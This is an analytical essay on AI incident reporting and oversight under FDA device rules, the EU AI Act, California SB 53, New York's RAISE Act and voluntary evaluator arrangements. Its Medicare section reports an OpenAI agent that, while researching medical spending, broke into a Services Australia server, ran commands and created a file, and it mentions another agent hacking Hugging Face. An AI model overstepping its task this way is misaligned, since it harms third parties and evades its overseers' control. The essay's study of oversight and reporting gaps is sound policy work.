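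MAUDE's event categories can also be misleading. It listed two deaths among the AI reports, both of people using the DarioHealth monitor, but neither report attributed the death to the device. HeartFlow's software, which analyses heart scans, gave a patient a falsely reassuring result. The company traced the mistake to a human analyst and reported an injury. Babic and colleagues consider the injury label inaccurate, but the FDA's rule counts user error among the ways a device can contribute to harm, so HeartFlow was probably right to file the report.

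Recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects a device or removes it from use, provide a partial check on the reports. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k), the route by which most AI devices reach the market. Under 510(k), the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one and need not test it prospectively on patients.

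Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024 and counted 43 that had been recalled. They searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries, 16 of them in the EU, where device law applies alongside the AI Act. Only 52 of the 903 devices appeared in MAUDE, and 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. The researchers matched devices by name and may have missed some, but an outsider who watched both sources would probably have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices.

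Both studies looked at whether clinical testing before sale made a recall less likely. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without reported validation. In Ren and colleagues' data, 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6 percent of those with one. The link was much weaker after they adjusted for other characteristics, and their results are compatible with no effect. Testing before sale would in any case miss a fault that began when a hospital changed its equipment.

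### A scanner upgrade

Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 head scans a month and 50 of them show bleeding in the brain. An AI triage tool moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologists' queue. Its sensitivity, the share of real bleeds it flags, is 92 percent. The hospital then upgrades the scanner's software. The new images look cleaner to a person but differ from the images the tool was trained on, and the tool's sensitivity falls to 80 percent.

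| In an average month | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that show a bleed | 50 | 50 |
| Bleeds flagged | 46 | 40 |
| Bleeds missed | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms | 38 | 38 |
| Total alerts | 84 | 78 |

The tool now misses six more bleeds a month. If twelve radiologists share the work equally, each sees one extra miss every two months. The radiologist still finds the bleed, but perhaps two hours later, when the scan reaches the front of the ordinary queue. The treating doctor sees a slow diagnosis on a busy night. If the patient does badly, it may be impossible to tell whether the delay mattered.

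A single miss is not clearly a malfunction either, because the maker never promised that the tool would catch every bleed. Babic and colleagues make the same point about software that predicts the probability of a disease. Such software may still be working properly if it gives one healthy patient an 80 percent chance of being ill. Something is wrong if it gives 100 patients that same chance and only 30 are ill, but no individual case would reveal the problem. Their table contains only two reports under QAS, a code the FDA uses for radiology triage software.

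The hospital could catch the fault by comparing the tool's alerts with the radiologists' final diagnoses every month. At the old sensitivity, ten or more misses would occur by chance in only about one month in 180. Counting alerts alone would probably miss the fault, since a fall from 84 to 78 alerts is well within normal variation. The hospital should also break the results down by scanner and patient group, because a fault on one of five scanners would barely change the average.

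This kind of monitoring will make the tool look better than it is if the radiologists overlook the same bleeds. A small hospital with five bleeds a month might need a year of data to notice the change. The manufacturer could notice it sooner by pooling results from many hospitals, but only if the hospitals sent the final diagnoses as well as the images.

The reporting rule gives manufacturers little reason to collect those results. A company must notify the FDA within five working days after its managers learn, from "any trend analysis", that reportable events require action to prevent substantial harm to the public. But the rule does not require the company to compare its software's outputs with patients' diagnoses, so a company that monitors its tool closely could have to report problems that a competitor with less monitoring would not.

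### The FDA's request for comment

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA said that changes in patients, clinical practice or data inputs can make an AI device less reliable, a problem called drift. It acknowledged that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, using tests that are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked companies and hospitals how they measure performance in use, where they get the data, what makes them investigate further and how they protect patients' privacy.

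The FDA's request for comment was for discussion only and proposed no rules, and the comment period closed on 1 December 2025. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes how the agency's approach had gradually changed before the request, from an early idea for a special approval route for adaptive algorithms to detailed recommendations covering a product's whole life, including continuous monitoring.

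In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database for reports on all the products it regulates. The agency planned to move device reports there by the end of May and retire MAUDE, but *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still used the old database in August. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), AEMS is meant to provide faster updates, older records and automatic charts, but does not change what companies must report. Faster publication would help people spot a cluster of injuries, but not in the case of the scanner upgrade, because there would be no reports to publish.

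Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should report every quarter any significant changes to the training data and any changes in the conditions of use. They also want manufacturers to check how their software performs for different groups of patients. In the scanner case, these checks would be more useful than the reports of changed conditions, because the hospital might never tell the manufacturer about the upgrade.

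The FDA would also need staff to review the results. In early 2025 it lost about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the unit that was its main source of expertise on the safety of medical AI, according to current and former employees who spoke to Reuters. The unit's work included checking whether a model's performance deteriorated over time. A government spokesperson said the agency was still recruiting and applied the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products.

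### TruDi and the missing evidence

Public adverse-event reports may not show whether AI contributed to an injury, even when patients are badly hurt. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

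A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury from TruDi's roughly three years on the market without AI. After AI was added, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including at least ten injuries between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were.

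The increase is large enough to justify an investigation, but it does not show that the AI was at fault. The second period was longer, and surgeons may have used TruDi in many more operations. Hardware could also make the system inaccurate without any error by the AI. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0420-2026* (2025) reports that TruDi's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, recalled an adapter in October 2025 because certain combinations of hardware versions might make the system miss its specified accuracy. The recall notice does not link this fault to the reported injuries.

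Two patients who had strokes after surgeons used TruDi have filed lawsuits in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them also claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra told Reuters that the reports show only that "a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury.

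Integra is right that the reports cannot establish the cause, which means they cannot rule out the software either. An investigator would want the raw signals from the instrument tracker, the position the software calculated, the image on the surgeon's screen and the software version. Reuters could not review the surgeon's records in one case or the supporting material in the other, because judicial protective orders covered both.

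Reuters also found at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 episodes and found that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying the data, not to the AI, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. Medtronic's account may well be accurate, but someone reading the reports in MAUDE has no recordings to check it against.

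### Who holds the images, and what the FDA can obtain

The evidence about an AI device is usually split between its maker and the hospital. In the scanner example, the hospital has the images and the final diagnoses, while the manufacturer knows how it trained the model and what score triggers an alert. The tool's output for each scan might be in the hospital's archive or on the manufacturer's server, or it might not have been kept after the radiologist closed the alert.

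When someone identifies a possible reportable event, the hospital and the manufacturer must each keep a file on it, the hospital for two years and the manufacturer for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. The file may refer to medical records and engineering reports instead of including copies. FDA staff can inspect and copy the required records at any reasonable time, and can demand further information about a reported event if public health requires it. If a patient had a stroke during surgery, the agency could therefore ask the manufacturer for the navigation data, if the system had saved any.

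Patients have much weaker rights under the reporting rule. They can ask the FDA for everything in a report that concerns them, but the report may contain only a short account of what happened, without the images or the software's output.

The FDA's access to event files would be little help with the scanner upgrade, because nobody would have opened a file. The agency can also order studies of certain devices after they go on sale, but it would need some reason to choose this one. Even then, the study might have to collect new data, because the reporting rule does not require anyone to save an AI tool's output in routine use. The hospital could have a year of scans and diagnoses but no record of which bleeds the tool had flagged.

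## The EU AI Act: serious incidents, logs and the military exclusion

The hospital in the scanner example could have no record of which bleeds its AI tool had flagged. The European Union's AI Act addresses that problem by requiring many safety-critical systems to log events automatically. It also gives regulators access to the logs and requires companies to report serious incidents. The Act dates from June 2024, but an amendment of July 2026 postponed its main duties until December 2027 or August 2028 (both texts are listed on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library). The Act does not cover systems used only as weapons.

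These duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists examples such as safety components in transport, AI for robot-assisted surgery, CV-sorting software and credit scoring. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as recruitment or border control. Others are safety components of products, such as lifts, that need an outside safety check before sale. Most duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, and a few fall on the "deployer", the organisation that uses it.

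Suppose a company sells a border force a surveillance drone with a vision model that detects people in the video. The model marks an overloaded dinghy as empty, so the officer on duty sends no rescue boat, and three people drown.

### From the drone's log to the regulator

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor its performance. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which images led to a match and who verified the result.

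The drone detects people but does not identify them, so its maker could largely decide what to log. If the maker logged only the people the model detected, the log would have no entry for the dinghy, because the model detected nobody in it. An investigator would also need the video, or at least the model's scores for objects it did not classify as people.

Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data-protection law, sets a different period. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years. If the victims' families took a year to identify the drone overhead, they might find that the company still had the technical documentation but that nobody had kept the logs from that night.

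Article 21 lets a national authority that gives its reasons demand logs from the provider, but only logs the provider controls. The border force would probably store the drone's recordings on its own servers. To get those, the authority would have to rely on the deployer's duty to cooperate and on the EU's general law on product inspections, which lets authorities demand data and enter premises.

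The authority would normally be a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products already on sale. For border-control systems, it must be the data-protection regulator or a similarly independent body. Article 74 gives these authorities full access to a system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data where they need it for their work. They can see the source code only if tests and audits have proved insufficient and they need the code to check compliance. This restriction matters less than it might seem, because a neural network's code reveals little about why it missed a dinghy. An authority could learn more from the training data, which might have contained hardly any examples of dinghies at night.

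Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in service, including data from deployers. This comes closer than the American device rules to requiring the kind of routine check that would have caught the scanner fault, but the Act does not specify what to measure. The Commission, the EU's executive, was originally supposed to set a mandatory template for monitoring plans. The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Companies can now fit their plans to their own organisation, but regulators will find the plans harder to compare.

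### What counts as a serious incident

Article 73 requires the provider to report any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 does not require reports of near misses, so none would be due if a second officer had noticed the people in the dinghy in time. A report might still be due under Article 26, which requires deployers to inform the provider and the authority, and to stop using a system, if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The border force would first have to recognise the missed dinghy as a sign of a wider fault.

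The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

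*Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is the best indication of how the Commission reads the law, but it is unfinished. A passage on medical devices introduces an example and then leaves it blank, and a sentence about when companies should contact outside certifiers breaks off at a colon.

The draft defines causation broadly. An error counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have, even if a human decision came in between. In one example, software analyses a medical image incorrectly, a doctor relies on the analysis, and the treatment harms the patient. By the same reasoning, the drone's model indirectly caused the drownings if the officer would have sent a boat had the model marked people on the screen.

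But the draft guidance excludes incidents that result from "unexpected errors by the system-users". The drone's maker could argue that the officer should have looked at the video. That would be a poor excuse, because people who watch screens all night are known to trust the software, and the Act requires designers to take account of that tendency. Unless the final guidance is clear on this point, providers will be tempted to classify such cases as user error and not report them.

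The draft is less consistent on fundamental rights. It would limit reports to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale", such as a recruitment tool that excludes candidates by ethnicity. Yet its examples of indirect harm include one person whose loan application fails because software wrongly labelled them unreliable. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that industry had widely criticised the vague terms in the Act's definition. The draft clarifies some of them. Serious harm to health includes any condition that puts someone in hospital, and damage to property counts only if it exceeds 5 percent of the purchase price and stops the owner from using the property as intended.

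### Deadlines and the company's own investigation

| Result | Latest time for the provider's report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", broadly one that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

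These deadlines are outer limits. A provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and after a death it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The count of days starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The Act does not specify when the deployer's knowledge is enough to start the count. If it was enough here, the drone's maker could lose several of its ten days before it heard about the drownings.

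A provider may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline and a full one later. The draft recommends this when an infrastructure operator still does not know after two days whether the damage is irreversible.

The border force would also have to tell the provider immediately, meaning within 24 hours under the draft, and then the authority. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the border force would have to take over the provider's reporting duties. The authority should therefore hear from two organisations with different interests. This is an advantage over the American crash-reporting order, under which one company's report is usually enough. However, border forces may have their own reasons not to report, and the Act lets law-enforcement bodies withhold sensitive operational data.

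After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authority, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the causes. Under the draft, such alterations include software updates, changes to log files and the overwriting of training data. This would stop the drone's maker from quietly retraining its model and then telling inspectors it could not reproduce the fault.

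The rule only requires the provider to inform the authority before altering the system, not to wait for permission. If the authority took a week to read the notice, the provider might already have replaced the old software. Article 73 gives the authority seven days after a report to take appropriate measures, which may include a recall, so a well-staffed authority would probably react in time. But some member states were late in setting up their authorities, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

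A more basic objection is that the company investigates itself. Cruise's staff knew from their own video that the car had dragged a woman, but left the dragging out of their reports. A European authority could demand the recording, but it would first need a reason to doubt the company's account. That reason might come from the deployer's separate notice or from a complaint, which anyone can make to the authority if they think someone has broken the Act.

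The penalties are uneven too. The Act's standard list of fines, which go up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, covers a deployer that fails to report a serious incident. The list does not name Article 73, so national law would mostly determine what happens to a provider that fails to report one.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, has stronger powers over companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose AI model, such as a recruitment tool that runs on the vendor's language model. These companies generally report to the office. The July amendment lets the office enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to retain data. The office can also fine companies for breaking any provision that applies to them, including Article 73. But it does not supervise AI in regulated products or in critical infrastructure, where incidents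 are most likely to kill people.

### Who else would see the report

National authorities must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident, but Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports. A European journalist who wanted to know how often drones had missed boats might therefore find no reports to count. American crash and device reports are incomplete, but anyone can download them. Article 73 does not require exposure data either, so even the Commission could struggle to calculate an incident rate from the reports.

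Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents if they need them for their work. Since the July amendment, they have to request them through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They can still go directly to the company where other laws allow it. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies, including their names and any fines, but most incidents will not lead to such a decision.

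The draft guidance lists public trust as one aim of incident reporting. Secrecy during an investigation is compatible with that aim, and the drone's maker has a legitimate interest in hiding its training data from competitors. The Commission could respect both and still publish a yearly count of incidents by type of system, with short anonymous descriptions.

### Medical devices, power grids and duplicate reports

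For AI medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Manufacturers report deaths and injuries under the EU's medical-device law instead. Software that analyses scans for diagnosis is usually a medical device, so the draft's leading example, the misread medical image, would normally fall outside Article 73. A diagnostic tool that worked much worse for one ethnic group might still be reportable under Article 73 as discrimination, and perhaps also under medical-device law if patients were harmed.

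A similar exception applies to uses such as credit scoring and controlling power grids if the provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. In the draft, the Commission applies this to banks and to operators of energy, water and transport services. In one of its examples, software that decides where to cut power during a shortage systematically chooses poor districts, which would be reportable under the AI Act as discrimination. If the same software wrecked a substation, the grid operator would report the failure under the EU's cybersecurity and infrastructure laws, which require a first warning within 24 hours.

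That division seems sensible unless the software comes from an outside vendor. Article 73 exempts a provider only if the provider has an equivalent reporting duty, but the draft seems to exempt every AI system in these infrastructure sectors, whoever supplied it. If a substation failed, the grid operator would report the failure, but the vendor would have no duty to report, even though it might be the only one able to explain the cause. Under this reading, the two-day reporting deadline for infrastructure incidents would also apply to very few cases. Elsewhere, the draft contradicts this reading by treating a severe outage that an operator has reported under cybersecurity law as a serious incident under the AI Act too, if the damage is irreversible.

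Companies have a fair complaint about duplicate reports. In its draft, the Commission concedes that a manufacturer of lifts or toys might have to report the same event under both the AI Act and its own product law, and that a personal-data breach could require another report. The Commission put off explaining how the rules fit together and asked companies for examples. But reports from a vendor and an operator do not necessarily repeat each other, since the operator knows what broke and the vendor may know what the model did.

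Article 73 does not cover some products. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and the draft confirms that the Act's reporting rules do not apply to AI components in them. If a robotaxi injured someone in Berlin, its operator would report under vehicle law.

The exemptions may grow. Under the July amendment, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act. It may then limit the Act's duties for the products those laws cover, including the duties to log automatically, retain logs and give regulators access to them. The overall level of protection must not fall, but product laws written for hardware may contain few requirements for logs.

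### When the duties begin

The amendment postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as border control and recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent website's page on the amendment, gives the delays as 16 and 12 months. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect.

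The status of Article 73 is less clear. It has no start date of its own, so it falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still displays. The amendment does not list it among the postponed rules, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* states that the general start date stayed the same and only certain duties moved. Read alone, Article 73 seems to have applied since that date.

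In practice, Article 73 probably applies to no systems yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, has been postponed, so no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. The amended transition rule supports this reading, because it exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. This includes every system on sale today. The amendment does not state this conclusion, but a provider that failed to report an incident in autumn 2026 would have a very strong defence. The same reasoning applies to the duty to monitor systems after sale.

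The exemption for existing systems could last much longer than the postponement, because it covers a type and model rather than individual units. If a bank's supplier sold one copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, it could go on selling identical copies for years without having to meet the Act's logging or reporting duties. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the border drone, must still comply by 2 August 2030, but those intended for private buyers have no final deadline.

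A supplier would also have a reason to avoid significant changes, since one would make the whole Act apply to its system. This could discourage the supplier from fixing a serious fault. It is unclear whether retraining a model counts as a significant change in design, just as it is unclear under the Pentagon's directive when a modified weapon needs a new review.

The European Union said it postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The Commission had wanted the rules to start only once it confirmed that the standards were ready, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates. Banks welcomed the extra time, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen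 Problem* (2026), considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

During the delay, the EU will collect no compulsory incident reports under Article 73, even as companies put many of these systems into use. Delaying may still have been better than starting without authorities able to read the reports, and the Commission could use the time to finish its guidance.

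### The same model at the border, in a factory and in a weapon

The Act does not apply to AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, the Act can cover a vision model in one product but not the same model in another.

| Where the model works | Status | Report if it misses a person and someone dies |
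|---|---|---|
| Drone that looks for people at a border | High-risk from December 2027 | Within 10 days |
| Factory robot that stops when a worker comes near | Machinery law, with AI requirements due by August 2028 | Depends on rules the Commission has yet to write |
| Drone that attacks the people it detects | Outside the Act | None under the Act |

Until July 2026, the Act's high-risk rules were going to apply directly to AI in machinery, such as the factory robot. An amendment that month moved machinery to the same group as cars and aircraft, and required the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law, including for logs, monitoring and incident reports. These must apply by 2 August 2028. If the model only checked finished parts for scratches, it would normally not count as a safety component, so its maker would not have these duties.

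The Act does not require a log, a retention period or a report for the weapon, even if its software is identical to the border drone's. The exclusion exists because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Member states can write their own rules for their armed forces, but the UN negotiations have not produced a treaty that requires them to keep engagement logs.

According to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, although armed forces can still use it for military ones. If the border force lent its drone to the army for a week, the Act would not cover that week's military flights and would apply again when the drone returned to border patrol.

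Governments might also interpret "national security" too broadly. After the drownings, a ministry could claim that the drone had been on a national-security mission, so neither the border force nor the manufacturer had to report anything. That claim should fail if the drone was also doing ordinary border control that night, because the exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for the excluded purposes. But the evidence would be in the mission orders, which the ministry could classify, and a regulator that never received a report might not know there was anything to challenge.

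The exclusion also affects what the manufacturer shares about faults in its model. Suppose an army discovers that the model often overlooks people in small boats, and tells the manufacturer in confidence. Once the high-risk rules apply, the manufacturer must investigate any risk it knows of in its border drone and inform the civilian authority, but military secrecy might prevent it from explaining how it found out or handing over the recordings that show the fault. If the failure were instead discovered in the border drone, the manufacturer would have to report it to the civilian authority, but the Act would not require anyone to warn the army that its weapons used the same model.

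## General-purpose AI models: state laws, EU rules and evaluators inside the companies

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell software firms, hospitals and armed forces access to the same general-purpose model, which these customers build into their own products. The targeting system Maven, for example, reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the Iran war. A fault in such a model could affect all these products at once, and the model's maker may hold evidence that the user doesn't have.

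Suppose a vendor builds ambulance-dispatch software on a general-purpose model. After a model update, the software ranks a heart attack as a minor call, and the caller dies. The dispatch centre has the final ranking, and the vendor has the prompt it sent and the model's answer. Only the model's maker knows what changed in the update and whether other customers had similar failures. On a classified military network, the armed force might hold the whole record without the maker seeing any of it.

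### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose models. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, for example from an autonomous cyberattack;
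- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The dispatch death would probably not count. The model gave a bad answer, but nobody stole it or lost control of it.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model, but it does not require a log.

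The public will not see these reports, because the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act (bill text published by Sidley). The state may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). From 2027, the emergency office must also publish an anonymized yearly summary. Large developers also send the office a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Those assessments are confidential too.

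New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Otherwise, the final amendments brought it much closer to California's law. New York's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

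Hochul also agreed with lawmakers that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge if an unaffiliated company had modified the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This is fair to the developer, but if a weapons maker had retrained the model, the developer's report might explain very little, and the state would have to get the rest from the weapons maker.

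The EU's rules for general-purpose models are separate from its rules for high-risk systems, and the July 2026 amendment did not postpone them. Article 55 of the AI Act requires makers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act sets no number of days. The EU's code of practice does, counting from when the company learns that its model was involved:

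| Result | Latest time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, as the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models* confirms. Under the code, incident reports should include much more than California requires, such as an analysis of the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any data on related near misses. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 and, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

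If the ambulance caller had died in Lyon, the company that made the model would have had ten days to report the death, provided it knew its model was involved. The company might never have found out unless the vendor or the dispatch centre told it.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. No injuries have been reported. The case is useful because the country's parliament later obtained almost 100 pages of emails and texts about who knew what and when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them in a timeline.

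Someone at OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands without a password on the Medicare statistics server, through the server's public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

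OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2.42am Canberra time on 10 September, it emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email was sent.

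The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell the victim. The Australian government then lost more than a week, partly because OpenAI had reported the break-in by its own software to a general tip-off address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

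None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

| Law | Would it have required a report? | Who would have received it? | Deadline, counting from 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | California's Office of Emergency Services | 27 August |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force, and probably not even if it had been | New York State | 15 August |
| EU Article 55 and the code | Arguably | The EU's AI Office | 17 August |

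SB 53 does not cover the breach because the agent caused no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses. The law's deception clause does not apply either, because it covers a model that deceives its own developer, and this agent got around the security of someone else's server.

It is less certain whether the EU rules would cover the incident. The code's five-day category fits a break-in reasonably well. The Act's preamble covers incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, so internal use would not automatically be exempt. But the Act defines a serious incident by its results, and OpenAI could argue that reading program files and leaving a test file did no serious harm. It could also argue that the EU had no jurisdiction over an agent on a server in Australia that was never released in Europe.

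All three deadlines in the table start from 12 August because, as with American crash reports, they run only from when the company learns of the incident. According to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI also did not notice that another of its agents had spent days hacking the AI company Hugging Face until well after others had contained the attack and alerted the FBI.

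Services Australia's staff confirmed that the vulnerability described in OpenAI's email existed. They could not check OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, because OpenAI held the agent's full transcript. The company offered to provide "supporting evidence", which would help, but it would choose what to send. Australia now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The simplest lesson for its drafters is to require notice to the owner of the affected system as well as to a regulator.

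### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 the two companies began letting outsiders work inside their offices. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that included working with external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic went first with *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, which announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. It does not pay METR for the work, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家.

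OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is checking whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work.

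| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who and how long | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| What they can see | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and legal advice | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
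| What they can say about the limits | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, although it could under an earlier arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that arrangement, but Anthropic removed nothing from the review. OpenAI's assessors also write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

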